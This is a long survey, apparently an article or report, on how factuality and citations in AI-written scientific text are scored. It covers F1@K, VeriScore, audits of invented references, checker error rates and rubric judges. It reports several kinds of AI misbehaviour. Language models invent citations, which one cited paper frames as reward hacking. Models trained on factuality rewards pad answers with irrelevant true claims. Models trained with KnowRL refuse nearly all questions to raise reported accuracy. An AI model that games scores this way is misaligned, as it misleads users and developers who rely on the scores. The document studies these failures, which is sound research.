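Answer A has higher precision, and B has a much higher F1@20. B contains 12 more supported claims than A, but it also has nine unsupported claims, compared with three in A. Someone who will check every sentence may prefer B, while A is probably the better choice for someone who will paste the answer into a grant application.

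The formula shows how hard a target can be on short answers. When an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}.$$

For answer A, that is 18/32. The score treats the answer as if it needed $K$ claims, whether or not the question required that many. If $K$ were nine or lower, A would beat B.

*HalluLens* (2025) reports SAFE scores that depend heavily on $K$, the target number of claims, which is based on the answer lengths people prefer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at $K = 64$.

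VeriScore instead sets $K$ for each subject area to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, which gives values from 11 to 32. Adding a few long-winded models to a test can therefore lower the other models' scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and another 56.0, and they attribute the lower score to shorter answers (about nine sentences against 16).

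Researchers still use VeriScore, but not always with the same target $K$. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 and sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims.

A small change to the definition of recall matters more. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) divides the total number of claims $T$, including unsupported ones, by the target $K$, so that $R = \min(1, T/K)$. With a target of 20, an answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.62 under either definition. Adding four invented claims lowers the score to 0.55 under the original definition but raises it to 0.67 under the new one. Training a model on the new score would therefore reward it for inventing claims.

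Under either definition, "recall" is weaker than the usual measure, which is the share of necessary points that an answer includes. Any 20 supported claims are enough for full recall, so a summary of caffeine and sleep could achieve it with 20 textbook facts about caffeine and no mention of a sleep trial.

### One pass, longer claims and whole sentences

VeriScore is slow because it processes each sentence and each claim separately. Rajendhran and colleagues counted 14 calls to a language model to split a typical 14-sentence answer into 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 more model calls to label the claims. These 60 calls, including the searches, take about 100 seconds for one answer.

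VeriFastScore, a replacement for VeriScore, searches the web for each sentence of an answer before splitting the answer into claims. A small model trained for the task then reads the whole answer with all the search results, and lists and labels the claims in one pass. This is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of whole systems. But the small model learned from VeriScore's output, so these correlations measure how well it imitates VeriScore, including any mistakes.

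Other researchers have tried to keep the context that is lost in splitting. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train a model to find the checkable part of a sentence, rewrite it to stand alone, identify the relationships in it, such as cause, time, comparison or negation, and only then split it. With the caffeine sentence, the third step should detect the word "because", so that the explanation is kept as something to check.

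Their model produced about eight claims per text on average, against 23 with FActScore's splitting instructions. VeriScore's instructions also produced about eight, so the model's small gain over VeriScore, about two points on a 100-point measure of correct verdicts, must come from better claims.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, go further and leave most sentences whole. Their program lists the pairs of things that a sentence connects, such as caffeine and lost sleep, and builds a network from them. If the network is in one piece and no two things in it are more than three links apart, a language model checks the sentence as it stands. Otherwise, the model checks each link separately, and one refuted link refutes the sentence. If some links remain uncertain, the program turns them into fuller claims and searches again.

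ElementCheck also has separate labels for sentences that the evidence refutes and sentences on which there isn't enough information. The marking of Kosmos's statements didn't make this distinction.

### Whether a cited work exists

When a scientific text cites its sources, a checker can start from those works. It needs to establish whether each one exists and whether it supports the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) credits CiteTracer, a recent citation checker, with usefully separating these two questions.

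Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a cited source exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that training on people's preferences may reward models for inventing citations, because a claim with an invented citation looks just as well supported as one with a real citation to anyone who doesn't check.

A program checks whether a cited paper exists by searching for its title in indexes of published work, testing whether the identifier leads to the same paper, and comparing the authors, journal and year. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 24,518 responses in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the 26 models to supply it without web search.

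| Result | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No paper with that title found | 55.4% |
| Real paper with a working identifier | 30.9% |
| Real title, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Model declined to answer | 1.7% |

The five models released in 2026 invented a smaller share of their references, 35.3%. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the right authors only about half the time. When it got them wrong, it typically had the first author right and made up the others.

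Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, at 10.2% of all requests, but it declined 52.1% of them. It invented 21.3% of the references it did supply, which is the figure a reader needs when deciding how far to trust a reference. Declining is still the better response when a model doesn't know, and leaving declined requests out of the rate would penalise honest models.

These rates probably overstate what a scientist would see in practice. Many current tools search the literature before they write, and 50 of the 69 passages came from papers whose printed reference was invented, so some may not have had an obvious real source. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models still invent citations when they can search the web.

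Earlier tests gave very different figures. In 2024 Asai and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, working from memory, invented 78% to 90% of its citations, although their figure for biomedicine, given earlier, is above that range. In early 2026, *GhostCite* tested 13 newer models and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested ten.

| Test | Models | Share of citations invented or invalid |
|---|---|---|
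| Asai and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | 78–90% |
| *GhostCite*, February 2026 | 13 models | 14% (DeepSeek) to 95% (Hunyuan) |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, March 2026 | 10 models | 11% (GPT-5-mini) to 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Topaz and colleagues, September 2026 | 26 models | 10% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 98% (Ministral 3B) |

The rows don't form a trend, because the tests used different prompts and different definitions of "invented". GPT-5's rate was 51% in *GhostCite*, and the 11% in the next row is for the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows that a single rate for "AI" is useless to someone who uses a particular model.

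### Invented references in published papers

Topaz's group also audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. In the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, as Retraction Watch reported in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

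The true numbers are probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The auditors estimated how many of the references they flagged were invented, but not how many invented ones they missed. They couldn't determine why the references were invented, and mention paper mills and misconduct as well as careless use of AI.

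Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked at 111 million references in preprints and journal papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

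Such audits can be badly wrong. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November İlter published a correction, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, which puts the rate of invented references at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012.

The first program read the references from PDF files, and its rule for spotting identifiers also picked up the text that followed them, so valid identifiers looked invented. Of the 939 citations it had flagged as phantoms, İlter matched 731 to references in the authors' source files, and none of those 731 was invented. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four that contained invented references.

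Nine of the 13 invented references were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct preprint number of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but invented its authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title, so a program that tests only whether the number works would accept it.

In İlter's new audit, the first automatic pass flagged 49 references as possibly invented, but only five were. It had classed another eight invented references as partial matches. İlter found these by searching again and reading the doubtful entries one by one. The new audit also has a separate category for failed lookups, since a database can fail to respond whether or not a paper exists.

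### Whether the cited work supports the claim

A cited paper may be real but have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. Hwang and colleagues' score therefore includes citation precision (the share of citations that support their claim) and citation recall (the share of claims that are fully supported).

| Claim | Citations | What the cited work contains |
|---|---|---|
| Late caffeine shortens sleep | Two | One trial showing this, and one paper about tea and mood |
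| 400 mg six hours before bed costs over an hour | One | A trial showing this |
| Caffeine delays the body clock at any age | One | A study showing the delay in young adults only |
| Decaffeinated coffee has no effect | One | The paper doesn't exist |
| Heavy drinkers lose more sleep | None | |

Two of the five citations fully support their claims, and a third, the study of young adults, supports part of the claim it is cited for. Citation precision is therefore 60% if partial support counts, as it does for Hwang and colleagues, and 40% if it doesn't.

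Citation recall is 2/5, or 40%, because only the first two claims have full support. If the evaluator left out the claim without a citation, recall would rise to 2/4, or 50%, and a writer could improve the score by citing less. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) prevents this by using a language model to identify uncited sentences that make factual claims needing a source. These sentences score zero for recall.

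The same paper's instructions for citation precision are lenient. The judge receives a snippet of the cited source and accepts it if it contains some key points of the statement, so a snippet about young adults would pass as support for the claim about every age. Even a strict judge can't determine from a snippet alone whether the source withdraws or qualifies the finding a few pages later.

Citation precision scores an invented paper and an irrelevant one the same, since neither supports its claim. Evaluators should count them separately, because an invented citation sends readers searching for a paper that doesn't exist, while an irrelevant one may be a careless choice.

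Real citations can also be poor choices. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes work by Algaba and colleagues, who had GPT-4o suggest 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A model that mostly cites highly cited papers can pass both checks and still miss a recent trial that a specialist would want to read.

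### What a passed check establishes

The label "supported" means that a text the program found agrees with the claim. Min and colleagues defined their score relative to a chosen source because sources can disagree. They found an error in a Wikipedia article, which said a film had won several awards for its director although a table on the same page listed only one. A checker that relies on Wikipedia would label the false claim "supported".

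FActScore also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. That is reasonable for biographical facts, but people write literature reviews partly because studies conflict. If one trial supports a claim and a larger one refutes it, the claim's label depends on which trial the search returns.

An "unsupported" label is just as easy to misread. Song and colleagues' annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that the evidence supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8%, and was inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most claims with that label are ones for which the search found too little evidence. Claims that summarize a whole literature are especially likely to get this label, because no single snippet shows what most trials have found.

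| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An index lists a matching work | The work may not support the claim |
| Citation support | The passage that the program read supports the claim | The passage may misrepresent the paper, or the paper may be wrong |
| Claim check | Some retrieved text supports the claim | The text may be unreliable, or better evidence may disagree |
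| F1@K | The answer has enough supported claims for its length and target | They may be trivial, or the main point may be missing |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no benchmark that covers every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

These checks also give every claim the same weight. In the caffeine paragraph, the year of the trial counts as much as the size of the effect, even though a wrong effect size is more serious because it could mislead a patient.

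Automatic fact-checking works worst on hypotheses. Nobody has published evidence for a new idea yet, so a fact-checker either leaves it out as uncheckable or marks it as unsupported. As a result, a system that repeats textbook statements will usually score higher than one that proposes something new.

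## Where automatic fact-checkers go wrong

A fact-checker can split a text badly, fail to find evidence, misread the evidence it finds, or give credit for claims that don't answer the question. Researchers have measured each of these mistakes, mostly on biographies and answers to general questions. The few tests on scientific text suggest that the checkers do worse there.

### Splitting the text into claims

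Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers. They judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete, meaning that a reader would need other parts of the answer to understand them correctly. Of the incomplete claims, 51% were missing a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE left out the condition, so the claim read as a forecast. Another 38% of the incomplete claims contained an ambiguous name or term.

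SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, all of them relations of time, cause or condition between statements, like the "because" in the caffeine paragraph. Liu and colleagues added a step in which three language models look for and repair such faults. This step left 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best rival method, so most of the problem remained.

Newer programs may split texts into claims more reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context. But the researchers were checking their own system, and their error rate isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' because the two teams sorted errors differently.

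There is also no standard size for a claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method split each biography into an average of 20.2 claims and another into 32.9. Scores therefore vary with the splitting method, as they did for the caffeine paragraph.

Magomere and colleagues found that their checker tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. *TriQua* (2026) presents a checker that keeps a claim's qualifiers and tests each one separately, but reports that this can be too strict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no published criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim into parts will preserve its truth.

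A single program can even split the same text into different claims when run twice. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They were testing five methods of training models to make fewer factual errors. They applied each to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with the original model on 490 biographies and 248 general requests. None of the texts was scientific.

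VeriScore labelled several odd claims "supported". In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it counted bare song titles as claims. In another biography, it counted the same statement, that a woman was a community leader, twice. Two of the study's researchers checked 300 of VeriScore's claims by hand, and both judged that 24 weren't claims.

### Finding the evidence

An automatic fact-checker counts a true claim against a text if its search finds nothing to support the claim, so its error rate depends on which sources it searches. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, three people with access to the whole internet checked 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of the claims, and SAFE matched it on 84%.

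FActScore did worse mainly because it checked each biography against only one Wikipedia page. The actor Lanny Flaherty's page doesn't mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejected that claim, although the film's page confirms it. The 70% shows how well FActScore tests whether claims are true, but Min and colleagues designed it to measure agreement with a chosen source.

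More searching doesn't necessarily help. The paper's own checker tries Wikipedia first, then runs one Google search for each claim that fails. It agreed with people on 89% of claims and cost $0.07 per answer. SAFE, which runs five searches per claim, cost $0.49. Many of SAFE's extra results were duplicates, and others seem to have distracted the model that reads them.

Amatya and colleagues checked the claims in model-written biographies twice, first against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia cut the untrained model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other models that wrote full answers also lost about 20 percentage points. Two of the trained models scored below the untrained one with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia. A developer who tried both sources could report whichever gave the higher scores.

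Evidence also goes out of date. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A scientific fact-checking dataset labels the claim true, and a 2011 study supports it, but later research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A checker that retrieves only the earlier work would label the claim "supported".

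### Reading the evidence

An automatic fact-checker can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of 300 claims, two researchers separately judged each claim using only the search results provided, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They gave the same verdict on 203 claims. Among those, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

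In other words, about a third of the rejected claims did have support in the search results. These errors come on top of the cases where the search missed the evidence. If the audit's rates held for all the biographies, the untrained model's precision of 35.1% would correspond to a true figure of about 57%:

$$0.351 \times 0.97 + 0.649 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57.$$

This estimate is rough. The audit left out claims on which the two researchers disagreed, and they had chosen equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. They agreed on 78% of claims (kappa 0.50), so part of the uncertainty comes from the researchers' own judgments.

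### Credit for irrelevant claims

VeriScore gives a true statement the same credit whether or not it answers the question. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant claims, then recalculated the scores. The table compares the effect of this and other scoring changes with the effect of training. It covers only the models that wrote full answers.

| Change | Biographies | General requests |
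|---|---|---|
| Drop irrelevant claims | Precision falls 4–7 points | Precision falls 11–15 points |
| Use Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls about 20 points | Not tested |
| Raise the target number of claims, K | Untrained model's F1@K falls from 0.44 to 0.33 | Falls from 0.68 to 0.57 |
| Train the model with one of the five methods | Precision changes by 7 points at most | By 4 points at most |

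Each value of K in the third row is the median for some group of models in the study. The largest changes in the last row are losses.

The relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so irrelevant claims have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* leaves out a relevance filter because its models' answers contained no completely irrelevant statements and because earlier work had shown that SAFE's filter discards good claims. But the paper tested GPT-4o, which probably knew more about the people it was asked about than a small model would. A small model that knows nothing about a person is more likely to write about something else, so irrelevant claims matter most with weak models and obscure subjects.

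### Training on the scores

Developers also use factuality scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. If a score gives credit for something other than accuracy, the model can learn to produce that instead.

One of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, FactGRPO, uses a reward whose main part is

$$\frac{S}{1+T},$$

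where $S$ and $T$ are again the numbers of supported claims and of all claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained this way admitted that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers plan gardens, consider the climate and think about the soil. That answer scored 0.93 on this part of the reward, which is what 13 supported claims out of 13 would earn (13/14). An admission with no padding would have scored zero.

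The reward is also supposed to include up to 0.1 for relevance. The run that produced the Suarez answer lacked this term, but in a second run that had it, biographies with more irrelevant claims still earned higher rewards on average.

These results show that padding raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to pad. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, at the bottom of the 36–46% range for models that wrote full answers. Amatya and colleagues also trained it for only about a tenth as many steps as the original developers did.

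*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports more direct signs of exploitation. Models trained on VeriScore gave correct but irrelevant information and replaced informative details with trivially true general statements. The paper gives examples instead of counts, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour was. It also proposes a competing reward that gives no partial credit, so padding an answer with true statements gains nothing.

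*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* measured how much precision a system can gain by writing less. GPT-4o's precision was 94.5% on biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% on those of about 500, seemingly because the model uses its most reliable knowledge first. A developer who rewards precision alone could therefore gain four points by shortening the answers, without improving the model's knowledge. The VeriScore reward in *Only Say What You Know* has extra terms for detail and relevance to prevent this.

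FAITH, another of the five methods, is the most extreme case of this kind. Its models were trained on short question-and-answer data and then wrote biographies that averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They had the highest precision on biographies, 37%, but averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer.

A model can also raise its score by refusing to answer. A third method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt scores $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average. This is more than the 1 point for declining only if $p$ is above two thirds, so the model does better by declining harder questions. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the models ended up refusing about 97% of questions or more. A fifth run, with a lower learning rate and a preliminary training stage, avoided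 this.

Accuracy scores that leave out refusals can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers, as happened with the released KnowRL model. On 500 factual questions, its refusals rose from 10.2% before training to 93.0% after, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35).

When a program checks a text against its sources, a model can score well by copying the sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier work on AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources, and readers found those answers less useful.

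Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods. On the shared test, only two gains over the untrained model were statistically significant. One came from FAITH's very short answers, and the other was a rise of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies after the relevance filter. Such training could still work, since Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, on a smaller budget than the original developers had, and started from a small model. The released version of another method, FactAlign, scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model on its original test.

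### Fact-checkers on scientific text

Huang and colleagues compared their own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, with SAFE, VeriScore and others on their 621 claims from AI-written research reports. The reference labels came from the final round of their Audit-then-Score procedure. "Unsupported" here covers both contradicted and inconclusive claims.

| Fact-checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Its acceptances that were right |
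|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| Accepting every claim | about 60% | 100% | about 60% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

SAFE and VeriScore were less accurate than a program that accepts every claim. They rejected about 60% of the supported claims. That figure follows from the makeup of the test, which has 120 planted errors and in which 27% of the other claims are unsupported.

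Automatic fact-checkers go wrong mainly because they read only search snippets. A snippet is often enough to confirm a birth date, but a claim in a research report may combine a method from one part of a paper with a result from another, or compare several papers. No single snippet states such a claim, so the checker rejects it.

The scoring rules also worked against SAFE and VeriScore, which judge atomic claims, because Huang and colleagues scored whole sentences. A sentence failed if the checker rejected any one of its claims. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 80% of true atomic claims, and its errors are independent. It will accept a true sentence of four claims $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the time. The test also included a larger share of important and suspicious-looking claims than a random sample would, so accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different.

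GPT-Researcher, a research tool that Huang and colleagues turned into a checker, made the opposite mistake. It accepted nearly every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported, because it counted sources on the same topic as support.

DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report to work out what a claim means, then searches for relevant documents and summarises each one. It then uses specific questions to find details that the summary left out, and searches again if there still isn't enough evidence. This costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $116 for a review with 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

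The figures for DeepFact-Eval are probably too high, because it was used in the last two audit rounds and so helped to revise the labels. But that influence doesn't guarantee a good score, since SmolAgents, the checker used in the first round, reached only 68.8%.

Datasets built without DeepFact-Eval are a fairer test of it. Its verdicts matched the existing labels on 84.6% of the claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from paper abstracts, and on 82.0% of the claims from Factcheck-Bench, a general set. On ExpertQA, a set of language models' answers to experts' questions, they matched the labels on only 55% of claims. But some of the ExpertQA labels may be wrong. When experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, they reached the same verdict as DeepFact-Eval on 28.

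*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic fact-checkers with people on short paragraphs about scientific concepts. Two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject checked claims in each of five fields, 958 claims in all.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 72% | 0.30 |
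| VeriScore with people | 69% | 0.27 |
| A version of FActScore with people | 61% | 0.05 |

This version of FActScore checked each claim against one survey paper on the topic, which won't mention everything that is true. VeriScore had an advantage because the human judges relied mainly on the web results it had found. Some of those results came from social media and other weak sources, so a claim could pass without scientific evidence.

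People did not agree much with each other either, and agreement varied widely by field, with a kappa of 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities. They also often disagreed about which statements needed checking (kappa 0.29). These disagreements make it hard to say how accurate a checker is, since people would be the ones judging it.

### Checking against a given document

Checking a summary against the paper it summarises is easier because the program doesn't need to search for evidence. LLM-AggreFact, a public test of this task, has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with a document and a human label for each claim. Its main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

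In November 2026, the model nimble-v4-max and the system GauntletScore (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) shared the best average, 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They have published its verdict on every claim, so others can confirm the score, but they have not published the program.

GauntletScore's results varied widely between datasets. It scored 90.6% on one and 60.0% on ExpertQA, where the other leading systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. ExpertQA contains long answers to specialists' questions and is probably the closest of the 11 datasets to a scientific report. Unreliable labels may explain part of the low score there too, although Huang and colleagues' experts disputed labels for factual correctness, not for support from a given document.

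When errors are rare, a fact-checker with almost 80% accuracy can raise more false alarms than correct warnings. Across the 11 datasets, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. If a summary has 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, the program would flag about eight of the 10, but also about 16 of the 90 supported ones. About two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms, and after a few of them an editor may stop checking.

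A checker can reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. One of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepts 89.1% of supported claims and catches 66.6% of unsupported ones. On the same summary, it would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 16 but miss three unsupported claims instead of two. A busy editor may prefer fewer false alarms, while a company submitting a drug trial report would probably want to catch as many errors as possible.

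### How checker errors distort comparisons

Evaluators often hope that a checker's mistakes will cancel out when they compare two systems. Let $e$ be the true share of unsupported claims in a system's output, $k$ the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and $c$ the share of unsupported claims that it catches. The checker then reports an error rate of

$$f = ec + (1-e)(1-k),$$

and the reported difference between two systems is

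$$f_1 - f_2 = (c+k-1)(e_1-e_2).$$

With GauntletScore's rates, $c+k-1$ is 0.59. If one system has 20% unsupported claims and another has 10%, the program reports about 30% and 24%. Both rates are too high, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about six, so a real improvement can look too small to matter.

That calculation assumes that the checker treats both systems alike. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five checkers on LLM-AggreFact and found that they often don't. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the remaining errors of small models by 7.3 points and those of larger models by 0.8. This would make a small model look worse than it was when compared with a larger one.

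Two checkers with the same accuracy can also be wrong in opposite directions. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller checker had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and the smaller checker overstated it by 11.2. Depending on the checker, a developer might conclude that the task was nearly solved or try to fix errors that didn't exist. The distortion was worse for whole summaries than for single claims, because one wrong verdict can change the label of a whole summary.

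GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems that Godbole and Jia compared, and the best open checker misjudged 20%. The checkers either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels did show. None of them reversed a significant difference. A system that a checker scores significantly higher than another is therefore unlikely to be clearly worse, but it may be no better.

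Godbole and Jia also identified two habits that could penalise good writing:

- Checkers relied heavily on shared wording. They often rejected correct claims that paraphrased the source, and caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from it. A scientific summary that changes "did not improve survival" to "improved survival" is an error of the second kind.
- Some checkers cut a long document into pieces and compare the claim with each piece separately. They are more likely to reject a claim that combines information from distant parts, such as a method on page 3 and a result on page 12.

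The checkers in that study date from 2024. The best had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% on another part of LLM-AggreFact, only about two points below the leaders of November 2026. Godbole and Jia advise anyone using a checker in a new field to first compare its verdicts with people's, separately for each system being evaluated.

### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Even a checker that got every verdict right would miss some errors. The most important for a literature review are omissions, which the marking of Kosmos's statements also missed. A review could describe eight small trials in which afternoon coffee shortened sleep, leave out the two largest trials, which found no effect, and still have a factual precision of 100%.

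Liu and colleagues measured omissions with lists of facts that an answer should contain. They made lists for 1,096 questions, using four language models' answers or popular answers on Reddit. The models with the highest precision did not always cover the most facts on the list. The lists made from the models' answers are also incomplete, because they lack any fact that all four models left out.

A text can also draw a wrong conclusion from true claims. Suppose a review correctly states that shift workers drink more coffee and sleep less than other people, then concludes that coffee is why they sleep badly. Both facts pass, and if the splitting step keeps the conclusion, the checker searches for a text that agrees with it without testing whether it follows from the facts. Any website that makes the same mistake could count as support. This weakness matters in practice because interpretations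 were the least reliable kind of statement when scientists marked Kosmos's output.

Programs can do better if the inference is arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which turns financial claims into formulas and tests them against companies' filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, whereas other checkers accepted between 6 and 92. The same approach could check a percentage in a review if it was calculated from a trial's published numbers, but not a judgement about what caused the result.

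A true statement can also mislead. "No trial has shown that decaffeinated coffee harms sleep" is true if nobody has run such a trial, but many readers will take it to mean that decaffeinated coffee is safe. *SoK* treats this as a limit of the methods it surveys, because readers infer more than a sentence says. Splitting the sentence into smaller true claims doesn't solve this problem.

A claim can lose a qualifier before a checker sees it, which can make a correct finding wrong and potentially dangerous. SciFact includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, and labels it true. The study behind the label found no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but the claim leaves out the words "common variants". In the same data, a rare mutation was about twice as frequent in patients as in healthy people, and other research links it to higher risk. Huang and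 colleagues' expert therefore relabelled the claim as false.

Finally, a checker that searches the literature can't verify a new finding or a new hypothesis. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFact-Eval can't do experiments or simulations to check them. If a research report's new results count toward its automatic score, a correct discovery lowers the score as much as an invented fact does. An evaluator should therefore leave those results out of the score and have someone rerun the analysis behind them, as the scientists who marked Kosmos's statements did.

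## Using language models and rubrics to score whole texts

Claim-by-claim checking misses omissions and faulty conclusions, and expert review of whole texts is slow. Many evaluators therefore give the whole text to an LLM judge and ask it to assess coverage, reasoning or overall quality.

### Setting up a judge

The evaluator first decides whether the judge will score one text at a time or pick the better of two. Scores can show whether a single review is good enough to use. But judges often give high scores, so a decent review and an excellent one may both get four out of five. A comparison makes the judge choose between them, but doesn't show whether either is good. Comparing every pair also takes more work. With ten systems, each question needs 45 comparisons but only ten scores.

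A judge model's instructions can be general or specific to the question. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with medical advice. A general instruction might be to check whether an answer includes all relevant clinical facts, which the judge can do only if it has learned those facts. A specific one might be to check whether the answer gives the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. A list of such criteria, often with points attached, is a rubric.

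Finally, the judge can give one verdict on the whole text or a separate one for each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes two problems with how judges give verdicts. When a judge marks several qualities at once, its verdict on one may affect the others, and when it has to answer yes or no, it will guess if it can't tell. Asking about each criterion separately and allowing a "cannot assess" answer reduce these problems, but a rubric with 20 criteria then needs 20 model calls per text.

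A language model judge may give different verdicts on the same text. Skalnes and colleagues ran their judge three times on each criterion and took the majority verdict. Reports of a judge's scores should give the model version, the full prompt and the number of runs, since changing any of them can change the scores.

### A sample rubric

Suppose a sleep researcher writes a rubric for the question "Does coffee in the late afternoon disturb sleep?" Two systems answer as follows, and the first gives a sound citation for its trial.

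- Answer A: "Yes. In one trial, 400 mg of caffeine six hours before bed cut sleep by more than an hour. Smaller doses do less. Regular coffee drinkers are immune."
- Answer B: "Probably. Caffeine late in the day can shorten sleep, especially in large doses. But the trials were small, and some people hardly notice."

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that 400 mg six hours before bed costs more than an hour of sleep | 4 | 4 | 0 |
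| Says that the effect depends on the dose | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says that the trials were small and that people differ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
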